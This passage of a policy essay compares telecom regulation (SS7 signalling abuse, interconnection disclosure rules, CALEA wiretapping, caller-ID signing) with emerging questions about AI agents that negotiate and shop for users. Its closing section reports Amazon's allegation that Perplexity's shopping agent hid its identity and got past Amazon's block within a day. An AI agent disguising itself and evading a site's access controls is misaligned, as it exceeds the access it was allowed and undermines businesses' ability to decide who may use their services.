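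These messages reveal who called whom, when, and which foreign exchange was serving Marta, but not what she and Luis say. Every mobile network has to answer some queries from other networks about where its customers are, because calls could not reach those customers otherwise. SS7 also carries text messages and helps networks authenticate handsets, according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

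### What carriers had to disclose

The international standard gave networks a common signalling protocol, but countries adopted their own variants and each carrier decided which features to introduce and when. If a manufacturer learned of a change late, its product could stop working. The carrier's own equipment business would have known months earlier, and most of the disclosure rules aimed to remove that head start.

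The first American rules came out of the Computer Inquiries, a series of FCC proceedings about telephone companies that also sold data services and equipment. From 1980, AT&T had to give competitors the same network information it gave its own subsidiary, at the same time. Later versions set a timetable that began at the "make/buy point", when a carrier decided to make or buy a product that depended on a new interface.

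Section 251(c)(5) of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, applies to all established local telephone companies. The FCC's *Notice of network changes* (2021) lists the changes that trigger a notice, including any that would affect a competitor's ability to provide service. The notice must give the date, the place and a contact person. According to PocketLaw's *Notice of network changes*, it must also refer to the relevant technical specifications, including those for signalling and routing.

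Section 273(c) dates from the same year and covers only the Bell companies, which Congress was allowing back into manufacturing. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, forbids a Bell company from disclosing the required information to anyone before filing it with the FCC, so the company's own factory cannot get it first. The company must also tell connecting carriers in good time what equipment it plans to install.

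The European Union had a similar rule in its 1999 directive on radio and telecommunications terminal equipment, which applied until 2016. The rule covered the interfaces between networks and customers' equipment, but not signalling between exchanges.

| Rule | What carriers had to disclose | How far ahead | To whom | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Inquiry rules (1980s) | Interface details that equipment makers and data services needed | Under the later rules, usually 12 months before the service began and at least six | First to firms that signed a confidentiality agreement, then to everyone | Early details, from firms that would not sign |
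| Section 251(c)(5) (1996) | Changes to the information needed to send and route traffic, or changes affecting interoperability | "Reasonable" notice, which the FCC usually set at 12 months, with less for quick changes | Everyone | Proprietary details, except from firms that signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Section 273(c) (1996) | "Full and complete" protocols and technical requirements for using the local network | Planned changes promptly, with a timetable but no fixed period | The FCC, which could order access for manufacturers | The subsection lists no exceptions |
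| EU directive (1999) | Specifications detailed enough to design equipment that could use every service | Before the service went on sale | Everyone | No exception for trade secrets |

All four rules dealt with the interface and let the carrier keep the design of its exchanges private, so they were much easier to comply with than the 1996 leasing rules.

Recent American experience suggests that disclosure caused few disputes. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) ended the duty to file section 251(c)(5) notices with the agency. The FCC had processed more than 400 in two years and received no opposing comments, and industry groups argued that filing had become pure paperwork. An alarm-industry committee objected that notices on carriers' own websites would be harder to find. The FCC replied that the notices were meant to promote competition, and that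 the established companies now have a minority of the voice market.

Carriers that have to announce their changes may avoid the ones that would cause trouble, so the lack of objections doesn't prove that the notices were useless. The FCC kept the more useful half of the rule, which requires carriers to publish the notices outside any paywall and to warn directly connected companies about short-notice changes and the removal of copper lines.

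### Microsoft's incomplete manual

A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can publish a specification that is incomplete or too expensive to use. The European Commission faced both problems with Microsoft. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had withheld the protocols that rivals' office servers for log-ins, shared files and printing needed to work properly with Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose complete and accurate specifications on reasonable terms, but let it keep its source code secret. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) treats the order as the legal precedent for compulsory interoperability.

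Microsoft produced documentation, but an independent trustee concluded that programmers could not build a working product from it. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €280.5 million. The two sides also disagreed about price. Microsoft had first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information and 3.87% for a patent licence. In October 2007 it accepted a single payment of €10,000 for the information, with an optional patent licence at 0.4%. In 2008 the Commission fined it €899 million for charging too much before that change, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

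Small developers waited more than three years after the order for a price they could afford. An order to publish therefore needs a test of completeness. The trustee used a sensible one, which was whether a competent outsider could build something that works from the document alone.

Incompleteness could become a problem with A2A, MCP or AP2, though price is not one at present. A large travel platform could follow A2A exactly and still make its offers in a private extension that rivals have never seen.

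### How strangers got onto a trusted network

SS7 has no built-in way to confirm who sent a message, detect tampering or hide the contents. Its designers assumed that only telephone companies would use it and that those companies would behave. That was reasonable when most countries had one national carrier. *Bad Connection*, an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that more than a thousand mobile operators are now connected. Many other firms are also connected, to send bulk text messages, check phone numbers or arrange roaming.

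British operators widened access further by renting out global titles, the mobile numbers that networks use as addresses for SS7 messages. Many tenants had ordinary reasons, such as running a small mobile brand or sending appointment reminders. But a message from a rented address appears to come from the operator that owns the address. The receiving network never agreed to connect with the tenant and may not know the tenant exists. Ofcom found eight operators with 85 such arrangements, involving 75 companies.

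With this access, an attacker can locate a phone, divert its calls and texts, or disrupt a network. Researchers publicly demonstrated the tracking in 2008. In 2016, unusual signalling from another European operator made about 30% of Telenor's network in Norway unstable. The following year, O2 Telefónica in Germany confirmed that attackers had used SS7 to get round two-factor authentication, the extra security codes that banks and other services send by text. Customers with 4G and 5G phones are also exposed, because these phones often also register with an older network as a fallback.

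Ofcom commissioned a study from Enea, which sells signalling firewalls and so has an interest in the problem. Enea examined traffic from January 2020 to February 2024 and ranked the +44 country code, which Britain shares with Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, sixth in the world as a source of threats. No other G7 country was in the top ten. In one case, somebody tracked a person in Latin America for about two years using hundreds of addresses, and several of the most active addresses had the +44 code.

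Citizen Lab traced more than 15,700 attempts to locate people since October 2022 to a single group of attackers. It had named one of the group's addresses, which belonged to a Swedish company, in a 2023 report. The report did not get the address disconnected, and Citizen Lab recorded another 1,700 attacks from it over the next year and a half.

### What regulators did about it

The industry tried self-regulation first. In March 2023 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, advised its members not to rent out global titles. It asked members that still did so to vet their tenants, monitor the traffic and end the lease of any tenant that had lied about its business. Ofcom concluded that the code had not worked. Firewalls had not solved the problem either, because some attacks use the same types of message as legitimate services, and blocking those messages would cut off the services.

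On 22 April 2025 Ofcom banned new leases immediately and required existing ones to end within a year. It gave two groups of users until October 2026. Both faced especially difficult technical changes, and Ofcom had found no misuse in either group. Ofcom could impose these rules because it allocates British telephone numbers and can take them back.

American regulators have mostly asked carriers for information. An advisory committee to the FCC recommended protective measures in 2018. In 2024 the FCC asked carriers what they were doing about tracking and told them to describe every attack since 2018, as Schneier (2024) noted in *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed*. Senator Ron Wyden wanted binding rules, including minimum security standards for every mobile provider and identity checks on anyone who rents a global title, according to the telecoms news site Commsrisk.

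In January 2025 the FCC ruled that a wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It withdrew the ruling that November and now prefers narrower rules and voluntary cooperation with carriers.

### Was publication at fault?

Publication did help an earlier generation of attackers. Before SS7, American exchanges controlled long-distance calls with tones on the voice line, and Bell engineers described the tones in the company's technical journal. Hobbyists and fraudsters built "blue boxes" that played the tones to get free calls. Secrecy would have delayed them, but probably not for long, because anyone on the line could hear the tones and some people learned to whistle them. SS7 solved this problem by moving the commands onto links that customers could not reach. This restricted who could send a command, but exchanges still could not check who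 had sent one.

A secret SS7 specification would also have had to go to every operator, every manufacturer of exchanges and every firm that sold roaming or messaging services. Operators already share confidential documents that list their network addresses and how they use them. Citizen Lab found that an attacker knew how a Liechtenstein operator had assigned its addresses in its document. If operators could not keep these details from attackers, they could hardly have kept a specification secret among a larger group of companies.

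Confidentiality made the attacks harder for outsiders to discover. Independent security researchers can inspect a public website, but they ordinarily can't watch traffic between mobile operators, so Citizen Lab needed logs and routing data from several companies in the industry.

The US cybersecurity agency commissioned an expert report on SS7 in 2022 and shared it with other agencies and Congress, but did not publish it. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, requested the report in 2024, sued for it in 2025 and released a redacted version in November 2026. Researchers had been describing SS7's flaws in public for more than a decade, so the argument for secrecy was much weaker than it is for a newly discovered flaw, which can reasonably be kept quiet while engineers repair it.

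Diameter, the protocol that does the same job in 4G and most 5G roaming, is a better test of the two explanations. Its specification is also public, but that did not prevent its designers from including encryption and a way for networks to authenticate each other. According to Citizen Lab, most operators have not put these protections into use, and attackers can still track people through 4G networks in many of the same ways.

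The operators' reluctance is understandable. Two networks have to adopt the protection before either can rely on it, and an operator that polices its own tenants mostly protects other operators' customers. An operator that pays for better security may therefore see little return until others do the same.

The encryption that protects online banking is also a published standard, and it stays secure because it relies on secret keys. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. SS7 had no keys for operators to protect, so I would put most of the blame on the missing authentication and only a little on publication.

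But authentication would not have stopped all the abuse. Enea gave Ofcom 64 examples of British addresses, or blocks of addresses, that attackers had used. About a quarter came from numbers that Ofcom had withdrawn, in some cases because the operator had gone out of business. A network that verified senders could have rejected those. About 40% came from three operators that openly rented out addresses. Their tenants' messages could have carried valid signatures, because the operators had agreed to let them onto the network. Somebody would still have had to find out what the tenants were doing and cut them off.

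The remaining 30% or so belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not rent out addresses. Signatures would not have prevented those attacks either, but would have made it harder for the operators to deny responsibility.

### Signing the caller's number

The set-up message for a telephone call included the caller's number, and each exchange passed the number on without checking it. This caused little trouble while telephone companies filled in the number themselves. Internet calling then let small firms make huge volumes of calls cheaply and enter any caller number they liked, so a fraudster's call could appear to come from a bank.

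The American fix is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Congress required them in 2019, and the FCC made large carriers use them on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. The caller's telephone company attaches to the call a signed statement containing both numbers, the time and one of three grades. Grade A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. Grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving company checks the signature against a certificate that only approved telephone companies can obtain.

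The results have been modest. TransNexus, which sells software to combat robocalls (automated calls that play a recording), found that roughly 40% of calls in its 2024 data arrived with a signature. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals are a poor measure of fraud because they include calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders, but they provide little evidence that signatures deterred robocallers.

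One reason is that older parts of the telephone network cannot carry the signature, so a call that passes through one arrives unsigned even if the first company signed it. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies that still use such equipment to adopt another form of authentication.

Another reason is that a robocaller can obtain a real number and receive an accurate A-level attestation. The signature confirms the caller's right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. It does make the source easier to trace, which is useful if somebody then acts. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 voice providers from its robocall database, so other companies had to stop accepting their calls. The agency has also adopted stricter checks on internet-calling companies that want direct access to American numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons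 to jam mobile phones*.

STIR/SHAKEN protects the caller's number. It does not prevent the tracking of mobile phones, because trackers exploit the separate messages that networks use to find a phone.

### Identity and exclusion for agents

Keeping agent protocols secret would offer even less protection than it did for telephones. Marro and Torr point out that AI agents can translate between data formats and operate websites designed for people. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. An agent that can work out an interface for itself doesn't need the documentation, but it still cannot forge a signature without the key.

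A2A makes signing Agent Cards optional, and operators' experience with Diameter suggests that many firms will not sign theirs. A fraudster could also register a domain that resembles the Hotel Aurora's and correctly sign a card for it. Marta's agent would need evidence that the domain belongs to a real hotel, and Marta would need to know whom to pursue if the room did not exist.

Rented identities could cause trouble among agents too. A company that hosts thousands of agents might sign all their messages with its own key, so a hotel would see the host's name but not the name of the customer using the agent. British security guidance makes a telephone operator responsible for what others do with its numbers. A similar rule for agent hosts would give them a reason to check their customers and give hotels somebody to complain to.

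Work on part of the problem has begun. *WG Action* (2025) chartered a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, to give bots and AI agents a cryptographic way to identify themselves to websites. The charter covers an agent that visits a hotel's ordinary booking page for Marta, but it excludes interfaces between agents, so it would not cover the same agent bargaining with the hotel's agent over A2A. The IETF also ruled out tracking bots' reputations, so each website decides for itself which bots to turn away.

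Somebody has to be able to exclude an abusive agent from more than one website, or it can move on to another hotel's. Ofcom had this power over British signalling addresses because it controlled the numbers. Nobody has equivalent control over agents, although the owner of a large registry of Agent Cards might acquire it by refusing to list some agents. If the owner also sold agents, it could exclude a competitor's and call this a security measure, much as AT&T did with other companies' telephones. Publishing the grounds for exclusion and allowing appeals to somebody independent would make that harder.

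## What did building wiretaps into telephone networks achieve and cost?

For most of the twentieth century, police with a court order could tap a telephone by attaching wires to the suspect's line. By the early 1990s this often failed because call forwarding sent calls to other lines, mobile phones had no line to tap, and digital exchanges mixed many conversations on one cable. At the FBI's request, Congress required carriers to build lawful wiretap access into their equipment through the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994. A government that wanted the same access to AI agents' messages would probably start from this law.

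### What carriers have to build

CALEA requires carriers to be able to carry out authorized wiretaps, but it gave the police no new right to listen. They still need a court order or other legal authority for each tap.

Suppose a judge in Denver authorises a tap on a man suspected of selling drugs. His carrier must be able to pick out his calls, leave out everyone else's, and send a copy to the police while he is talking, in a form they can receive at their own premises. The suspect should notice nothing, and the carrier must also protect its other customers' privacy and keep the tap secret.

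The Act treats call data separately from content. "Call-identifying information" is signalling that shows where a communication came from and where it went, such as the two numbers in the set-up message for Luis's call to Marta. Police can get this data more easily than content. According to AT&T's *Transparency Report*, a judge may approve live collection of dialled numbers if they are relevant to an investigation, whereas a wiretap requires probable cause and sworn testimony. If police have only the first kind of approval, the carrier must not tell them where the suspect is, beyond what his telephone number reveals.

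Congress also limited officials, who cannot require a particular design or stop a carrier from introducing a new feature. The industry writes its own technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published one counts as complying with the Act (a "safe harbour"). Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set another. The FBI soon asked for nine more functions, including a notice whenever somebody joined or left a conference call. The FCC ordered six of them in 1999. A court sent four of those back for better justification in 2000, and the FCC reinstated them in 2002, so the FBI got six of the nine functions through the regulator.

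A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. It may therefore sell encryption for which only its customers have the keys. The police also cannot switch on a tap inside an exchange themselves, because one of the carrier's employees has to do it.

According to the U.S. Code, Congress authorised $500 million for the first four years to pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. A Justice Department budget table lists about $201 million in a single entry for the fund that reimbursed them. Carriers pay to make newer equipment comply, unless the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable. The $500 million is a poor guide to the total cost because it leaves out three decades of later equipment.

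### Broadband, internet calls and Europe

CALEA exempts "information services", which include software for exchanging messages between computers. But it lets the FCC treat a service as a telephone carrier if the service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and the public interest favours doing so. In 2005 the FCC used this power to extend CALEA to companies that provide broadband over their own lines and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers, and gave them until May 2007 to comply. Universities and others sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2006 by two votes to one.

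The wiretap requirement did not extend to messaging apps. A broadband company has to be able to copy a suspect's internet traffic, but if an app has encrypted the traffic, the police receive a scrambled copy.

European governments agreed on common intercept requirements in 1995, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned them into a standard interface between carriers and the authorities. It has three channels:

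```
Handover to the authorities (simplified)
  channel 1:   the order: target's number, start date, end date
  channel 2:   call data: who called whom, when, for how long
  channel 3:   content: a copy of the conversation
```

National law determines whom the police may tap and who must approve the tap. ETSI's standard specifies only how the carrier delivers the intercepted material, so a manufacturer can build one intercept function and sell it in many countries. Anyone can download the standard, but the wiretap orders, call data and conversations remain secret.

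### What the official figures show

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51% of the applications. The average tap ran for 47 days. By the end of the year, police had arrested 5,633 people as a result of these taps, and courts had convicted 503. Convictions usually come later, and taps from earlier years led to another 1,217 convictions. For the 804 taps with a reported cost, installation and monitoring cost about $93,000 on average.

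These numbers show that investigators use wiretaps and that arrests follow, but not how many of the 5,633 people the police would have caught anyway with informers, searches or stored records. No official figure compares similar cases with and without a tap. The numbers also do not isolate CALEA's contribution, because the total includes hidden microphones, which need no help from a telephone company, and because police already tapped telephones before 1994.

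The count is also incomplete. Prosecutors had filed no report on 329 of the taps that judges authorised. The total excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance and taps to which one of the people on the call agreed, according to U.S. Courts' summary of the figures, *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The excluded part may be large. AT&T alone reported that foreign-intelligence orders for content covered between 15,000 and 15,999 "customer selectors", such as telephone numbers, in the first half of 2025.

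Wiretaps fell by 562 from 2024 to 2025, but the Drug Enforcement Administration's fell by 741, mainly because it had cleared a backlog the year before. The longer decline, from 4,148 in 2015, is stronger evidence of a trend.

Encryption is one likely reason for it. In 2016, The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* reported that state investigators had met encryption in only seven taps in 2015, down from 22 in 2014. Including federal cases, the 2015 total was 13, and investigators failed to decrypt four, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. These figures were a fair answer at the time to officials who said that encryption was blocking their work, but in 2025 investigators met encryption in 525 taps and could not read the messages in 486.

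Those 486 taps may still have produced something useful, since a suspect who encrypts some messages may also make unencrypted calls. But the figures leave out taps that investigators chose not to request because they expected encryption. Either way, a carrier's ability to copy traffic is less useful to the police than it was in 1994.

### The Athens taps

Intruders used the intercept function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the mobile phones of more than 100 people from August 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy.

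Ericsson, a Swedish company, made Vodafone's exchanges. A software upgrade had added the tapping function to them, but Vodafone had not bought the separate management system that carriers use to enter authorised taps and keep a list of them. The intruders installed their own software, which switched on the tapping function directly and hid its activity. When a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones.

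In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which accidentally stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden program. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The Greek public learned of the operation in February 2006, and the country's communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

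Whoever tapped the calls had deep access to Vodafone's exchanges and rare knowledge of how to program them. They might have been able to copy calls without a ready-made tapping function, but they would have had far more code to write and hide. A defender of lawful intercept could fairly reply that Vodafone had only half of the intercept system, and that the missing half might have exposed unauthorised taps. Ericsson supplied the tapping function to carriers generally, so Vodafone's exchanges contained it even though Vodafone was not using it for the police.

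### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the American press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into US telephone and internet companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) puts the number of American companies at eight or more, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) counts at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and reports that the group targeted the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Later estimates put the number of companies affected by the wider campaign in the hundreds.

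The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers stole customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

That last item suggests that they reached the carriers' wiretap systems. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2024 that they might have done so at AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Call Salt Typhoon Hack Breathtaking, Want FCC Action*. The privacy group EPIC goes further and attributes the hack's success to the system that CALEA made carriers create. The FCC instead found that the hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Two former officials told Gallagher that the group did not get in through SS7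 either, although one said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance.

The public evidence is consistent with the hackers entering through ordinary security failures and then finding the wiretap systems inside. If so, CALEA increased the damage from the break-in but did not cause it. Carriers need call records for billing, so those would have been there to steal anyway. But without lawful intercept, carriers would have had no list of the people the government was watching. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to learn which of its spies were under suspicion.

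Ordinary security also affected who was harmed. T-Mobile caught the intrusion early and largely escaped harm. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

The agencies that receive intercepted calls are targets too, so even if a carrier fully secured its own systems, its customers' calls could still be stolen from the police. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of a network it uses to manage wiretaps. The intruders entered through a supplier's infrastructure at a commercial internet provider, according to Justice Department notices described in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). The network held surveillance data and personal details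 of people under investigation.

### A security order that lasted ten months

In January 2025 the FCC issued a short-lived ruling on network security based on CALEA, the wiretap law. CALEA requires an employee to activate each tap, and the FCC read that section as a duty to keep intruders out. It warned that carriers would be unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication and limiting each employee's access. Carriers would also fall short if they left known flaws unrepaired. These modest demands addressed the kind of weakness that Salt Typhoon had exploited.

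The carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. By November the commission had a new majority, which withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. The majority argued that the section covers only taps inside a carrier's "switching premises" and that the earlier commission had wrongly extended it to the whole network. It also argued that interception means capturing a communication in transit, so copying stored data does not count. The majority noted that carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access and share more information about threats.

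The wording of the section supports the narrower reading. But the withdrawal replaced a binding duty with carriers' promises, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the carriers have kept them. Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. British mobile operators had a similar problem with rented signalling addresses, and their voluntary code failed.

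The withdrawal may not be final. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) that the withdrawal counted as a rule. The FCC should therefore have sent it to Congress, which can vote to disapprove new rules under a special procedure.

### Can access be limited to the police?

Many security researchers oppose built-in access because they doubt that a company can restrict it to authorized users. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen computer scientists and security specialists argued that an access function adds complexity, which produces flaws. They added that whoever stores the means of access becomes an obvious target, and that a company that provides access to one government will find it hard to refuse others. Their main concern was proposals to go beyond CALEA and guarantee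 access to encrypted messages. Such a guarantee would also rule out the common practice of discarding each encryption key after use, which prevents someone who steals a current key from reading older messages.

After Salt Typhoon, the FBI unexpectedly supported the researchers by recommending that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

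Police forces reply that investigators with a judge's approval are losing evidence they used to get, and American figures on encryption support this. In 2024, European police chiefs jointly rejected the idea that the public has to choose between secure communications and effective policing, and wanted companies to design services that provide both. The researchers answer that nobody has shown how to do this for end-to-end encryption at scale, and the police chiefs did not offer a design.

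Lawrence makes a more practical case for the telephone system. He observes that the three big American mobile operators together handle thousands of police requests a day through dedicated service centres and standard formats. He concludes that official access can work in a market with several competitors and many points of entry. He was writing before the Salt Typhoon disclosures. His evidence shows that the system delivers what the police request, but it doesn't show whether the system keeps other people out.

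The European Union is moving towards giving police more access to communications. In 2024, an EU expert group recommended extending intercept duties from telephone companies to messaging services. In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap on retaining communications data, cross-border intercept orders, and decryption. It scheduled a separate plan on encryption technology for 2026, measures on cross-border interception by 2027, and new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The roadmap promises to protect cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but whether it can do so depends largely on what the technical work finds. Tools that help police open a seized phone pose less risk to everyone else than a rule requiring every messaging service to make its messages readable.

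CALEA does not restrict end-to-end encryption, so someone can accept the researchers' case against breaking encryption and still support taps on ordinary calls. But the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases suggest that those taps are risky too, and that a government that orders companies to build access should also set and enforce security rules for it. The United States did so for about ten months.

### Would stored messages be enough?

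Congress had a good reason to make telephone companies build wiretap access into their networks in advance. Carriers do not record calls, so a conversation is lost unless someone copies it as it happens.

Marta's hotel booking is different because the Aurora can keep the messages, and so can her agent's maker if the agent runs on the maker's servers. Investigators who became interested in the booking a week later could get the messages with a warrant, along with her instructions and price limit, if neither company had deleted them.

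Telephone investigations already rely more on stored records than on live taps. In the second half of 2025, AT&T received 544 wiretap orders in the United States and 11,506 warrants or similar orders for stored content such as saved texts and voice messages.

AI companies receive such orders too. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police a user's content, according to its policy on law enforcement requests. It received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the next six months it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic, which defines content as users' prompts and its services' responses, received two content requests in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both.

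These figures cover all of the two companies' services, which are used mostly by people chatting with a model, and do not separate out agents that shop or negotiate. Still, police are obtaining conversations from AI companies without any equivalent of CALEA.

Live access would also achieve less with agents than with telephones, because two agents can finish negotiating the price of a room in seconds, before an officer has read the first message. It would help mainly when police want to intervene in a longer operation, such as a fraud in which a criminal's agent contacts new victims every day. Even then, police could instead serve fresh orders for stored messages at short intervals.

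How much a warrant would produce depends on where the agents run:

| Arrangement | What the police could get | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents on company servers | The messages from either side, and Marta's instructions from her agent's maker | Anything the companies have deleted |
| Marta's agent on her own laptop, the hotel's on a server | The messages, from the hotel | Her instructions and price limit, unless they seize the laptop |
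| Both agents on private devices, with messages passing through an encrypted relay | Addresses and times, if the relay keeps them | All content, unless they get into one of the devices |
| An agent company in another country | Whatever the company holds, if the law there allows it | Possibly everything, or the records may arrive too late |

An ordinary merchant is likely to keep a record of its sales, so Marta's laptop is not much of an obstacle when the other party is a hotel. Two criminals whose agents deal only with each other are a harder case, and a duty modelled on CALEA would not solve it. The relay has no key to the messages, so the encryption exception would excuse it from decrypting them. If people ran the agents on their own machines, there would be no company for the duty to apply to.

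Deletion is the easiest gap to narrow. American law lets the authorities tell a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days while they apply for an order. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. A preservation request cannot recover messages the provider has already deleted. Lawmakers could require companies to keep some records for a set period, but thieves could then steal them.

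A live intercept function inside an agent company would expose more than a telephone tap does. A tap on Marta's phone would capture what she told the hotel, while a tap on her agent could also capture what she told the agent privately, the other hotels on her list and perhaps her login details. One company might hold this for millions of people, so an intruder who took over the function would gain more than the Athens wiretappers did. A CALEA for agents looks hard to justify at present, because warrants for stored messages already cover most commercial cases and the function would not help with agents on private devices. It would be easier to justify if agent companies began deleting messages immediately and investigators could show that this was losing them serious cases.

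### Does intercept law already cover agents?

In the United States, CALEA applies to the broadband company that carries Marta's messages. But A2A messages normally travel over an encrypted connection, and the company doesn't have the key, so it could give investigators little more than the addresses and times. If her agent telephoned the hotel and spoke to the receptionist, the carrier would have to be able to tap that call like any other.

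The company that runs the agent probably falls outside CALEA because its service appears to be an information service. To cover it, the FCC would have to find that agents had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. That finding would be hard to justify for software that books hotel rooms, but easier if people began using agents to pass messages to one another instead of calling.

Even if CALEA does not cover a company, a court can order it to help with a wiretap under the older federal wiretap law, which applies to communications providers and any "other person" whose help is needed. CALEA added a duty to prepare for such orders in advance. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered an order that had made a company listen to conversations in a customer's car through its roadside-assistance system. The court agreed that the law could require such a company to help, but ruled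 against the order because listening in had disabled the customer's emergency service and the law allows only a minimum of interference. By the same reasoning, a court might order an AI agent company to copy a suspect's future messages if the company could do so without disrupting the service. No leading case has settled this for agents.

It is also unclear who counts as a party to an agent's conversation. Under federal law one party can usually consent to a tap, so the Aurora could let the police watch its exchanges with Marta's agent. Whether the agent's maker could also consent may depend on whether a court sees the maker as a participant, as Marta's representative or as a company that merely carries her messages. In 2025 a federal judge in California let callers proceed with a claim that Google had eavesdropped on them through AI software it supplied to other firms' call centres. At that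 stage, the judge found it enough that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The ruling concerned California's privacy law, but the same question could arise with agents.

European law has a similar gap. The EU's telecoms code covers "interpersonal communications services", such as email and messaging apps, and its preamble is based on the assumption that a human is involved on at least one side. If Marta's agent bargains with the hotel's agent while she is asleep, a court could find that she is involved through her instructions, or that two programs are exchanging data. National intercept laws often build on the code's definitions, so the court's finding could decide whether an agent company in Europe must be able to provide wiretaps.

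The law is clearer on stored messages. EU rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 2026, let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover telecoms companies and many online services that store users' data, probably including companies that host agents. Portuguese investigators could therefore seek Marta's messages from a provider's office in Ireland without first asking the Irish police. They could not use such an order to receive her future messages as her agent sends them.

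## Should businesses have to deal with other firms' agents?

Marta's agent was able to book a room because the Hotel Aurora chose to deal with it. Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, has refused agents from Perplexity and Meta. American courts have considered whether an agent breaks the law by using a shop's website despite the shop's refusal, but no American law requires Amazon to let agents in. The European Union requires a few very large technology companies to connect with other firms, but none of these requirements covers a purchase like Marta's.

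### Amazon sues Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find products on a website and buy them through the user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public pages of its site. Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules and that Amazon's systems could not tell the Assistant from a human customer.

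A browser normally sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity bypassed the barrier with an update within 24 hours. Amazon sued for computer fraud on 4 November.

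Perplexity replied that its users' passwords stayed on their own computers and that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon* puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at $68.6 billion, and an agent looking for the best product is unlikely to click on a sponsored one. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Amazon was developing similar tools, including Rufus, which recommends products, and Buy For Me, which lets people buy from other brands inside Amazon's app. Amazon could be right about the security risks even if it also wants to suppress a competitor.

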